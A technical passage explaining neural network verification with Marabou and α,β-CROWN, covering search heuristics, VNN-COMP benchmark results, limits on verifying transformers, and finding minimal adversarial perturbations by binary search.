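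Wu and colleagues tested DeepSoI on 990 queries about networks that classify digits, objects or traffic signs, or steer a taxiing aircraft. Each query had an hour of processor time. Marabou solved 463 queries when it only checked the relaxation between splits, and 711 when it ran DeepSoI instead. Both versions started with the same DeepPoly bounds and used the same rule for choosing splits, so DeepSoI probably accounts for most of the gain. Choosing splits by pseudo-impact raised the total to 730. ERAN, another verifier that runs on ordinary processors, solved 663. ERAN solved more than Marabou when each query had less than about 30 seconds, possibly because DeepSoI spends longer at each search state and easy queries benefit more from quick splits.

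### Splitting by changing bounds

The split on the first ReLU creates two cases. In the active case, x is at least −0.5 and h₁ equals x + 0.5. The triangle relaxation still requires h₂ to be at least 0 and at least x, so f = x + 0.5 − 2h₂ is at most 0.5. In the inactive case, x is at most −0.5, both ReLUs output 0 and f is 0. Both cases contradict f ≥ 0.6, so Marabou returns UNSAT, which certifies the input at radius 1.

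Splitting on the second ReLU would also work and would need less computation, because DeepPoly alone then gives f ≤ 0.5 in both cases. If Marabou splits on the first ReLU instead, DeepPoly's bound in the active case is 1 or 1.5, depending on α, and Marabou still has to solve the linear program.

The extra variable a = h − z lets Marabou split a ReLU by changing only bounds. For the first ReLU, the active case sets the upper bound of a₁ to 0, and the inactive case sets that of h₁ to 0. To undo a split, Marabou restores the old bounds, so it no longer needs to store a copy of the whole tableau. Wu and colleagues found that splitting this way more than halved the running time of Marabou's simplex engine.

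Marabou's developers also compared version 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries from four applications, running both without Gurobi. Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. These figures reflect the combined effect of all the changes, including DeepPoly, DeepSoI and the faster preprocessor.

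### Parallel solving

*Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) describes Marabou's split-and-conquer mode, which splits a query into independent parts and divides them among several processor cores. Each part has a time limit. If a part runs out of time, Marabou splits it again and gives the new parts more time. The whole query is SAT if any part is SAT, and UNSAT only if every part is UNSAT.

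The parts can cover different ranges of an input or different phases of a ReLU. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of splitting an input between 0 and 4 into one part from 0 to 2 and another from 2 to 4. In the network above, cutting the input range at 0 has the same effect as splitting on the second ReLU. Dividing input ranges works well when there are few inputs, and Marabou does this by default for networks with at most ten, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. For a 784-pixel image, halving the range of one pixel usually changes little, so Marabou splits on ReLUs instead.

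When Marabou divides a query by phase, it can choose ReLUs whose input range is balanced around zero, on the theory that the two parts will then be about equally hard. In the example, the second ReLU's range of −1 to 1 is balanced, unlike the first's range of −0.5 to 1.5.

A separate portfolio mode runs the whole query on every core, with a different random seed on each. DeepSoI then explores the choices in a different order on each core, and Marabou can stop as soon as one core reaches a verdict.

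### Gurobi as an optional engine

Marabou has its own simplex engine but can also call Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. Gurobi can solve the linear programs within DeepSoI, and may do so faster than the built-in engine. Some of the stronger bound-tightening methods require Gurobi or a similar program. Marabou can also preprocess the query and tighten its bounds, then give Gurobi the whole remaining problem, including the choice of phases.

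Which engine is better depends on the network. In the 2022 experiments, a version that gave Gurobi the whole query solved 77 of 90 queries on the smallest digit classifier, compared with 70 for DeepSoI with pseudo-impact. On one of the aircraft networks, Gurobi solved 40 of 90 and DeepSoI solved 71.

### Sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid and tanh activation functions are smooth curves, so splitting them into two phases does not make them linear. Marabou first bounds the curve with straight lines above and below it, then solves this relaxed query. If it finds a solution that doesn't lie on the true curve, it adds constraints that exclude that solution and tries again. The general technique is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR).

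Suppose a relaxed solution gives a sigmoid the input z = 2 and the output h = 0.95. The true output is about 0.881. The sigmoid is concave for positive inputs, so its tangent at z = 2 never falls below it there. The constraint h ≤ 0.881 + 0.105(z − 2) therefore excludes the false point but no true ones in that range. If the false point is below the curve, a single straight line may not be able to exclude it while keeping all the true points, and the solver may have to split the input range.

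If the relaxed query is UNSAT, so is the original. But a finite number of straight pieces can't match a curve exactly, so the process may never reach a verdict.

*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) introduced this mode for queries that join an image classifier to a generative network. The experiments covered sheared digit images and photographs with artificial fog. The radius ε increased from zero in steps of 0.02, and the verifier had 20 minutes to prove robustness. Refinement certified larger changes than DeepPoly alone and did better than a search that split on ReLUs but kept the initial lines around each sigmoid.

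### A robustness query in Python

The function below asks whether a chosen rival label can win, or tie, anywhere in an l_∞ ball around an image:

```python
from maraboupy import Marabou
from maraboupy.MarabouPythonic import *

def find_violation(image, label, rival, eps):
    network = Marabou.read_onnx("digits.onnx")
    X = network.inputVars[0].flatten()
    Y = network.outputVars[0].flatten()
    for var, value in zip(X, image.flatten()):
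        network.setLowerBound(var, max(0.0, value - eps))
        network.setUpperBound(var, min(1.0, value + eps))
    network.addConstraint(Var(Y[rival]) >= Var(Y[label]))
    return network.solve()
```

The file `digits.onnx` holds the trained network in ONNX, a common exchange format. `X` and `Y` list the indices of Marabou's input and output variables. The loop restricts the input to the ball and keeps every brightness between 0 and 1. The last constraint describes the violation. `solve` returns the verdict. If the verdict is SAT, it also returns the values of the variables, which include the altered image. With ten labels, the user calls the function once for each of the nine rivals.

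Marabou also runs from the command line, with a network file and a property file. Isac lists the main options in his 2026 tutorial: `--snc` turns on split-and-conquer, `--num-workers` sets the number of parallel workers, and `--branch` selects the rule for choosing splits.

### Better starting bounds

Several groups extended Marabou in 2025 and 2026. Some of this work improves the bounds before the search begins.

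The triangle relaxation treats each ReLU separately, so in the network with threshold 0.6 it allows h₁ = 0.75 and h₂ = 0 at x = 0. Considering both ReLUs together shows that h₁ − h₂ never exceeds 0.5. The difference is exactly 0.5 if both are active, at most 0.5 if only the first is active (since x is then at most 0), and 0 if both are inactive. The second can't be active without the first. Adding the single inequality h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0.5 to the relaxation gives f ≤ 0.5, which proves UNSAT without a split.

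Such inequalities take time to compute, and a large network has a huge number of node combinations. Shmuel and Katz therefore compute them only for groups of two or three nodes. They choose each group from one layer, using a score adapted from rules for choosing splits. For each group, their method finds the best bound in every combination of phases and keeps the weakest of these bounds, as in the example. They call this partial multi-neuron relaxation. Marabou applies it only before the search starts, because repeating it after every split would take too long.

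Marabou solved 301 of 344 robustness queries about digit classifiers with the new method and 202 with DeepPoly alone, with a limit of almost four hours per query. A version that computed joint inequalities for nearly all nodes solved only 94, which supports computing them selectively. Much of the gain over DeepPoly alone came from one network with eight layers of 100 nodes, where the number of queries solved rose from 33 to 98 out of 100.

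The test set was narrow. Four of the six networks had 36 queries each, and all 144 queries were about the same image. None of the networks used only ordinary ReLUs, and most used leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to 0. The gain on standard ReLU benchmarks is therefore hard to predict.

### Trying splits before choosing one

Pseudo-impact is quick to compute because it reuses information from DeepSoI. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, use more computation to choose which ReLU to split. At each of the first five levels of the search, their version of Marabou selects ten candidate ReLUs. For each candidate, it tries a split, makes a second split in both of the resulting cases, tightens the bounds and counts how many other ReLUs now have a fixed phase. It then restores the original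 state and makes the most promising split. Below the fifth level, it returns to a faster rule.

If a split fixes a ReLUs in one case and b in the other, its score is

ab/(a + b + 1).

This favours splits that make progress in both cases. Fixing nine ReLUs in one case and one in the other scores about 0.8, while fixing five in each scores about 2.3. The trial splits can also produce permanent bounds. If a node's z is at least 0.2 in one case and at least 0.1 in the other, z is at least 0.1 overall, so the node's ReLU is active whichever split Marabou makes.

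Davis and colleagues tested the method with two rules for the deeper splits: pseudo-impact, and an established rule called BaBSR that estimates each ReLU's effect from its bounds and the network's weights. The tests had a limit of 30 minutes per query and covered three collections:

| Queries | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
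| 235 on patterns of active and inactive nodes (NAP) | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| 120 on networks used in computer systems (NN4Sys) | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| 2,000 on four digit classifiers (MNIST) | 1,082 | 1,101 | 1,073 | 1,083 |

Lookahead's largest gain was with BaBSR on the NAP queries, where the number solved rose 57%, from 30 to 47. Over all 2,355 queries, the totals rose by only 2% to 3%. The 57% gain also depended on the lookahead depth, since changing the depth from 5 to either 4 or 6 reduced the number solved from 47 to 36. On two of the eight combinations of digit network and rule, lookahead solved slightly fewer queries.

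Lookahead saves time mainly on hard queries. One NN4Sys query took 538 seconds without it and 66 seconds with it, including 7 seconds for the trial splits. An easy NAP query slowed from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds with lookahead.

### Learning from contradictions

PICID, a clause-learning solver built on Marabou, records which splits caused each contradiction. In the example, f can't be positive if the first ReLU is inactive, whatever the second does, so PICID could record "the first ReLU is active". It uses CaDiCaL, an established SAT solver, to store such clauses and choose phases. Isac and colleagues compared PICID with Marabou's proof-producing mode on four collections of queries. On 180 ACAS Xu queries, PICID reached 95 UNSAT verdicts, or 110 with parallel solving, compared with 87 for Marabou. On 540 digit queries, it reached 209 UNSAT verdicts compared with Marabou's 165, but found only 25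 counterexamples compared with Marabou's 35. On queries that all the Marabou-based versions solved, PICID reached UNSAT verdicts two to five times as fast on average. Neither PICID nor the proof-producing mode uses DeepPoly, because proofs for such methods are hard to produce. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much clause learning would add to Marabou's default mode.

PICID can learn from a contradiction only after reaching it. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, present a method that looks for useful facts before the search. It sets each open ReLU to active and then to inactive, runs a quick bound-tightening pass each time, and records which other phases follow. In the example, making the first ReLU inactive requires x ≤ −0.5, which makes the second inactive too. Therefore, an active second ReLU forces the first to be active. A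 SAT solver combines many such implications and can sometimes rule out a set of phases without any arithmetic.

The implications also shorten the clauses that PICID learns. If phases A, B and C cannot hold together, and A implies B, then A and C cannot hold together. PICID tries to shorten every clause before storing it, and repeats the initial pass when the search has permanently fixed more phases.

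Davis and Wu added this to PICID and ran each query for up to 20 minutes. UNSAT verdicts rose from 99 to 124 on ACAS Xu, from 102 to 137 on digit classifiers, and from 242 to 266 on SafeNLP, a collection of language-processing networks. But counterexamples on SafeNLP fell from 596 to 575, so only three more queries were solved there overall. They attribute this loss to the changed search order, which can delay reaching the case that contains a counterexample. The initial passes took 2.6% of the running time on ACAS Xu and 19% on the digit classifiers.

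### Reusing conflicts in later queries

Elsaleh and colleagues store a clause for each combination of phases that a query rules out, so that related queries can reuse it. When a later query starts, Marabou loads the clauses that are still valid into a SAT solver. After each round of bound tightening, the SAT solver checks whether the current phases conflict with a clause or force another phase.

Clauses can be reused only for smaller balls, so the order of the queries affects which clauses are reusable. A binary search for the largest robust radius moves to a smaller radius only after a SAT verdict, so its reusable clauses come from queries where the solver found a counterexample after ruling out other cases.

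Elsaleh and colleagues searched for the largest robust radius around each of 1,000 digit images, to within 0.001. Reusing recorded conflicts let Marabou complete 185 searches instead of 160 and cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds. Marabou recorded an average of 107 conflicts per search, but inherited clauses closed a case or fixed a phase only about eight times.

Reusing clauses helped more when Marabou repeatedly divided the input range. Each part lies within the original range, so Marabou can reuse every clause from that range. On 491 queries from the training of a safety certificate for spacecraft docking, reuse cut the average time from 84 to 44 seconds and raised the number of solved queries from 489 to 491.

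The third test searched for small sets of pixels that are enough to determine a traffic-sign classifier's answer. Only 70 of the 1,000 images produced conflicts that later queries could use. On those 70, reusing the conflicts reduced the average set size from 849 to 844 pixels in the same time.

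## How large a network can be certified, and how long it takes

In 2026, the leading solver settled every query in one collection about an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases), but it left more than a third of the queries unsettled on two transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to what a solver can certify, which also depends on the size of the input region, the number of ReLUs whose phase stays undetermined and the kinds of layer.

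### The ACAS Xu tests of 2017

The first networks that Reluplex verified were from ACAS Xu, a system that gives an unmanned aircraft one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. An earlier design looked up the advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern because certified aircraft hardware has limited memory. Its developers trained 45 networks to replace the table, which together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It has five inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds) and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues pointed out that this cannot rule out errors in cases that were not simulated.

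Their comparison with general-purpose solvers on eight queries gave these times within the four-hour limit:

| Solver | Queries answered | Time per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| Z3 and CVC4 | 0 | – |

All eight queries were satisfiable, and each only tested whether one output could reach a certain value. The comparison therefore measured how fast the solvers find a solution, but did not measure how fast they prove that none exists. Gurobi was faster than Reluplex on the three queries it answered.

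The main experiment covered ten properties, most of which did require proofs:

| Property | Result | Total time for settled cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | Holds on 41 networks, timeout on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advisory | Holds on 1 network, fails on 35 | 23 hours |
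| 3 and 4. The network never advises "clear of conflict" in two kinds of situation with an aircraft directly ahead | Both hold on all 42 networks tested | 11 hours |
| 5. If an aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Holds on 1 network | 5.4 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. The advisories are consistent in a given region | Each holds on 1 network | 50, 28 and 5.5 hours |
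| 7. With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | Timeout on 1 network | – |
| 8. With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Fails on 1 network | 11 hours |

Reluplex settled 166 of the 171 combinations of network and property, in about ten days of computing. The failures of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory. The failure of property 8 was a real fault, an input for which the network's output differed from that of the table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

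The local robustness tests show how the time grows with the radius. For three of the five inputs tested, the times in seconds were:

| ε | Point 1 | Point 3 | Point 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 57 (UNSAT) | 1 (UNSAT) | 6 (UNSAT) |
| 0.025 | 609 (UNSAT) | 53 (UNSAT) | 221 (UNSAT) |
| 0.05 | 24 (SAT) | 99 (UNSAT) | 1,331 (UNSAT) |
| 0.075 | 239 (SAT) | 436 (UNSAT) | 4,344 (UNSAT) |
| 0.1 | 135 (SAT) | 863 (UNSAT) | 14,560 (UNSAT) |

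At point 5, increasing the radius tenfold raised the running time from 6 seconds to four hours, a factor of about 2,400. This is probably because wider input ranges give wider ranges for the hidden nodes, so bound tightening fixes fewer phases and the solver has to split more often. At point 1, Reluplex found a counterexample at radius 0.05 in 24 seconds but took ten minutes to prove that none exists at 0.025. The counterexample also lies in the two larger balls, but Reluplex took longer there, presumably because each run searched its larger ball from scratch.

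Solvers have since become much faster. The ACAS Xu queries became a standard test, extended to 186 combinations of network and property. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three solvers settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds each. One of them, PyRAT, proved property 1 on all 45 networks in under three seconds per network, whereas Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours on the 41 it could settle. Newer hardware explains part of the gain, but a speedup of several thousand times is probably far more than hardware alone could produce.

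### Marabou's record in the annual competition

The competition, VNN-COMP, began in 2020 as an informal event at which teams reported their own results. Since 2021, the organisers have run all the tools themselves, on rented machines of similar price. A team can choose a machine with many ordinary processor cores or one with fewer cores and a graphics processor (GPU). An instance is a query with its time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. A correct verdict earns 10 points and a timeout earns none. Since 2023, the penalty for an incorrect verdict has been 150 points. The tool with the most points on a benchmark receives a score of 100 for it, and the others receive proportional scores, so skipping a benchmark lowers a tool's total considerably.

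Marabou was one of twelve entrants in the 2021 Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) report in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* that it tightened the bounds with DeepPoly, then divided the processor cores between Gurobi and a new search procedure, probably an early DeepSoI. In 2022 it came seventh of eleven, according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022). It took part in only five of the twelve scored benchmarks, which limited its score.

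Marabou's best VNN-COMP result was second of seven tools in 2023. It scored 594.1 points, behind α,β-CROWN (930.9) and just ahead of PyRAT (585.5), and ranked highest among the tools that ran without a GPU. But 100 of its points came from a benchmark on small transformers, where it reported proofs for all 200 instances. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, note that the α,β-CROWN team later found a fault in these results. Marabou had passed the queries to Gurobi, which could report that no solution existed when there was one. Without those 100 points, Marabou would have come fourth, and PyRAT would have been the best tool without a GPU.

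In 2024 Marabou came third of eight, behind α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, and did not take part in the transformer benchmark. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists the same version of Marabou's code as in 2023, so its drop of one place probably reflects changes in its rivals and the benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools, without Marabou among them. An eighth team withdrew during the evaluation, so we can't tell from the ranking alone whether Marabou entered. It was absent again in 2026.

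No recent test therefore compares Marabou with the leading tools on the same instances and machines. The improvements its developers published in 2025 and 2026 made it faster than its earlier versions, but it is unclear how far behind the leading tools it is.

### Why α,β-CROWN scales better

α,β-CROWN placed first in every competition from 2022 to 2026. Like Marabou, it computes DeepPoly-style bounds and splits ReLUs into their two phases. The main difference is what happens between splits. Marabou solves linear programs, mostly on ordinary processors, while α,β-CROWN keeps improving the bounds on a GPU.

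The α in the name is the slope of DeepPoly's lower line. Instead of fixing it at 0 or 1, α,β-CROWN adjusts it separately for each ReLU, by repeatedly moving it in the direction that tightens the final bound. The network from the previous section shows what this can achieve:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1.

The query asks whether f can reach 0.6. Without a split, the best choice of α gives an upper bound of 0.75, which is not enough. Suppose the solver splits on the first ReLU. In the active case, f = x + 0.5 − 2h₂, and the lower line gives h₂ ≥ αx, so

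f ≤ 0.5 + (1 − 2α)x.

With α = 1/2, the x term disappears and f is at most 0.5. In the inactive case, f = −2h₂ ≤ 0. Both bounds are below 0.6, so the result is UNSAT. Marabou needed a linear program to reach this result after the same split.

The β accounts for the splits. In a network with many inputs, fixing the phase of a hidden ReLU usually doesn't narrow the range of any single input, so a bound computed over the whole ball may not reflect the split. In a case that requires z ≥ 0, α,β-CROWN adds βz to its upper bound, where β is at least 0. The bound stays valid because βz is never negative in that case, and its maximum over the ball can fall. With α = 1 in the example, the bound is 0.5 − x, which peaks at 1.5 when x = −1. The active case requires x + 0.5 ≥ 0, so the solver can add 1·(x + 0.5), which makes the bound 1 for every x. The solver tunes β together with α.

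α,β-CROWN's calculations consist mainly of multiplying large matrices, which GPUs do quickly, and a GPU can process many cases of the search at the same time. Simplex is much harder to run this way because each pivot depends on the one before. α,β-CROWN's tuned bounds can also be tighter than those from a linear program, because a linear program normally takes the ranges of the hidden nodes as given, whereas α,β-CROWN can improve these ranges along with the final bound. For small networks, it can also call an optimiser such as Gurobi, which chooses the phases exactly.

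The eight highest-placed tools of 2026 all ran on the machine with a GPU. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, came second. It combines tuned bounds, a GPU-based search and several other established techniques. It settled 3,108 instances, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN.

### What the 2026 benchmarks cover

The regular track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the instances, with 1,982 UNSAT and 1,182 SAT verdicts. Almost a third of the instances came from SafeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN settled 91% of the other instances.

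The benchmarks include fully connected networks, convolutional networks (the usual design for images), residual networks with connections that skip layers, image generators and small transformers. A selection shows how loosely size and difficulty are related:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
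| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet, photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The lattice networks can have 67 million parameters, but many of their weights are zero and they have only two inputs, so a solver can cut the input range into small pieces. For VGGNet16, some queries allow a single pixel to change and others allow the whole image to change. All 18 verdicts are UNSAT, but this does not mean that the network is robust to large changes across the whole image.

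The size of the permitted change also matters for the MetaRoom benchmark, whose networks recognise objects in a room and have up to 7.4 million parameters. Three tools settled 99 of its 100 instances, but the permitted camera movement is as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that some ReLUs whose phase was fixed become open, which changes the difficulty without changing any output. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120 instances. PyRAT, which had settled every ACAS Xu instance, settled 94.

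The solved shares in the table are not certified accuracies. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, the proposers removed images that the basic CROWN method could certify. For the transformers, they also removed images on which an attack succeeded. The remaining instances are therefore harder than a random sample of test images.

Some tools can solve moderately sized logic problems encoded as networks, even though verification is hard in the worst case. One benchmark encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables, as networks with one hidden layer, much as Sälzer and Lange did in their hardness proof. Four tools solved all 100. Two others, NNV and n2v, found all 50 counterexamples but completed none of the 50 proofs, so a tool's success on SAT queries is a poor guide to its performance on UNSAT ones.

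### Different solvers for different queries

The overall ranking hides large differences between benchmarks. In 2023, the last competition for which per-benchmark results for Marabou are given here, five tools settled these numbers of instances:

| Benchmark (instances) | Marabou | α,β-CROWN | nnenum | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu (186) | 181 | 185 | 186 | 184 | 182 |
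| Lifetime of aircraft parts (62) | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Two-level lattice networks (32) | 22 | 32 | 18 | 32 | 22 |
| Image generators (21) | 13 | 21 | 17 | 14 | 19 |
| Computer systems, NN4Sys (194) | 34 | 194 | 22 | 83 | 40 |
| VGGNet16 (18) | 3 | 15 | 14 | 6 | 14 |

On ACAS Xu, nnenum came first without using a GPU. α,β-CROWN came fifth because a penalty on one other instance outweighed its lead over Marabou. On the larger computer-systems networks, α,β-CROWN settled more than twice as many instances as any other tool. Marabou was competitive on the small networks but far behind on the large ones. On the image generators, it found all 13 counterexamples but completed none of the eight proofs that α,β-CROWN did.

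By 2026, the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, equalled or beat every rival on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks. Its team had proposed seven of the 24, which could have favoured it, but the three on which it fell short were all among those seven. The other tools' results still varied widely. For example, nnenum settled all 60 instances about an aircraft-taxiing controller but only 22 of 180 in a benchmark of image classifiers with short time limits.

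SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, runs a standard attack and, if that fails, tries to prove the property with bounds alone, without case splits. It settled nearly half the instances in the regular track (1,551 of 3,373), including 149 of the 150 about malware classifiers. It also returned 14 incorrect results. A user with a new network could reasonably start with a method of this kind.

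A new user may also get worse performance from the leading tools than the competition results suggest. Teams can choose settings for each benchmark, and most know the benchmarks in advance. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, is an exception because its developers use the same settings for every benchmark.

### What a timeout means

When a solver times out, the network may be robust, or it may have a counterexample that the solver had not reached. Reluplex timed out on four networks for property 1 of ACAS Xu, and later solvers proved that the property holds on all four. In other cases, a counterexample does exist. On SafeNLP, for instance, α,β-CROWN found 662 counterexamples, while SobolBox, a tool that searches by sampling, found only 203 and left the remaining instances unresolved.

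Some tools return "unknown", which also scores zero. SuperSimple does this when its attack and its bounds both fail, and more time would not necessarily help. A complete solver that times out would eventually reach a verdict, but the times at point 5 suggest that this can take far longer than any practical limit.

Timeouts can make it impossible to say which of two networks is more robust. Ladner and colleagues report results for classifiers trained specifically to be easy to certify, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images, with ε = 2/255:

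| Network | Accuracy on clean inputs | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Possible range of robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% to 74.6% |

The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. The results show only that the wider network is harder to verify, and it could still be the more robust of the two despite its lower certified accuracy.

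Across six such classifiers, verification timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 images. The 2026 competition included 60 images from these classifiers, chosen to cover a range of difficulty, and α,β-CROWN settled 38. This benchmark probably indicates the current limit for image classifiers better than VGGNet16 does, even though its networks are smaller, because the whole image can change in every query.

### Transformers and language models

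Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are hard to verify even when tiny. The two in the competition classify CIFAR-10 photographs with about 60% accuracy on clean inputs. They have two and three layers, with three attention heads each. The proposers replaced one type of layer with a simpler one to make verification easier. With ε = 1/255 and 100 seconds per instance, α,β-CROWN settled 79 of the 200 instances in 2023 and 123 in 2026.

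The difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism that lets each part of the input influence the others. Attention multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, and it uses softmax, a curved function that turns scores into positive weights adding up to 1. Both operations remain nonlinear even when the ReLU phases are fixed. α,β-CROWN instead splits the ranges of the values that enter such operations into smaller parts, where straight lines approximate the operations more closely.

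Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances in 2026, but Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may fail to reveal incorrect proofs because its proposers had removed most images with known counterexamples. Marabou got a perfect score on the same benchmark in 2023, which turned out to be the result of a fault.

Language models are many orders of magnitude larger. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGGNet16 and over two million times as many as either transformer in the competition. Kimi K2, an open-weight model released in 2025, has about a trillion. Even if verification time grew only in proportion to a transformer's size, a query that takes 100 seconds on one of the small transformers would take more than 40 years on a trillion-parameter model. The time is likely to grow much faster than that, because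 the number of possible cases can grow exponentially.

*ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by NeuralSAT's developers Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen with Thanh Le, proposes a way to represent sets of values when verifying large GPT models. NNV also offers a method that scales to larger networks by giving guarantees that hold only with a stated probability.

A more modest goal is to verify only a small network attached to a language model. In SafeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 128 ReLUs classifies the list. One of its two classifiers detects users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical queries. To build a verification query, the proposers generate variants of a sentence with typing errors, changed words and paraphrases, and draw the smallest box around the resulting lists. An UNSAT verdict proves that the small network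 gives the intended label everywhere in that box. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 instances, 418 of them with a proof. The proof does not cover the language model, and a paraphrase that the model places outside the box can still receive the wrong label.

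## Counterexamples and the smallest adversarial perturbation

A SAT verdict comes with a value for every variable in the query, including those for the hidden nodes. Marabou returns these values in a table, which is empty after an UNSAT verdict. The counterexample consists of the values of the input variables.

### Checking a counterexample

Anyone can check a counterexample by confirming that it lies in the ball and running the network on it. The check takes a fraction of a second and does not depend on the solver. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues ignored the outputs that tools reported and recomputed outputs from the submitted inputs. When two tools disagreed, the one that claimed a violation had to supply a valid counterexample. Rounding can invalidate a counterexample that barely crosses the boundary between two labels.

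If the user ran a separate query for each rival label, the counterexample proves only that one rival scores at least as high as the clean label. A third label may score higher than both. Local robustness fails either way, but an attacker who wants a particular wrong label has to check which label the network outputs.

Verifiers also run this check during their search, since a relaxation can produce a spurious counterexample, an input that violates the property only in the relaxed query. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses spurious counterexamples to choose the next case split in α,β-CROWN. Suppose one ReLU's input ranges from −2 to 18 and is 8 at the spurious counterexample. The upper line of the relaxation allows an output of 9 there, which is 1 too high. Another ReLU's input ranges from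 −4 to 4 and is 0 at the same counterexample, where the upper line allows an output of 2, which is 2 too high. If both ReLUs affect the result equally, splitting the second removes the larger error, although its range is narrower.

### Why attacks can miss the closest example

Gradient attacks find counterexamples much faster than solvers do. The Carlini–Wagner attack, one of the stronger ones, looks for an altered input x′ that minimises

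d(x, x′) + c·g(x′).

Here d is the distance from the clean input x, and g is the amount by which the highest other score exceeds the target label's score, or 0 if the target label has the highest score. The constant c sets the balance between them. The attack follows the slope of this sum, so it can stop at a local minimum that is not the global minimum.

A network with one input shows how this happens:

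f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x).

The label is B when f is at least 0.5, and A otherwise. At the clean input 0.05, f is 0.05 and rises with x. An attack that follows the slope therefore increases x to 0.5, which is 0.45 away. The closest input with label B is −0.25, which is 0.3 away, but to reach it the attack would first have to lower f to 0. If ε is 0.4, the attack stops at 0.45 and fails, although the ball contains −0.25.

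### Binary search for the radius

The user can find the smallest perturbation by binary search, tracking the largest radius proved safe and the distance to the closest known counterexample. Each query tests the radius halfway between them. If the solver returns UNSAT, the tested radius becomes the new safe radius, and if it returns SAT, it also finds a closer counterexample, whose distance replaces the previous one.

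For the network above, the search can start with 0 as the safe radius and the attack's result, 0.45, as the known distance:

| Step | Safe radius | Known distance | Radius tested | Ball | Highest f in the ball | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.225 | −0.175 to 0.275 | 0.35 | UNSAT |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.3375 | −0.2875 to 0.3875 | 0.575 | SAT |
| 3 | 0.225 | 0.32 | 0.2725 | −0.2225 to 0.3225 | 0.445 | UNSAT |

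In step 2, the solver may return any input from −0.2875 to −0.25. The table uses −0.27, whose distance is 0.32. After step 3, the smallest perturbation must be between 0.2725 and 0.32, and at most six more queries narrow this range to less than 0.001. The last counterexample is then less than 0.001 farther away than the closest possible one. Carlini and colleagues call such an input a provably minimally distorted adversarial example.

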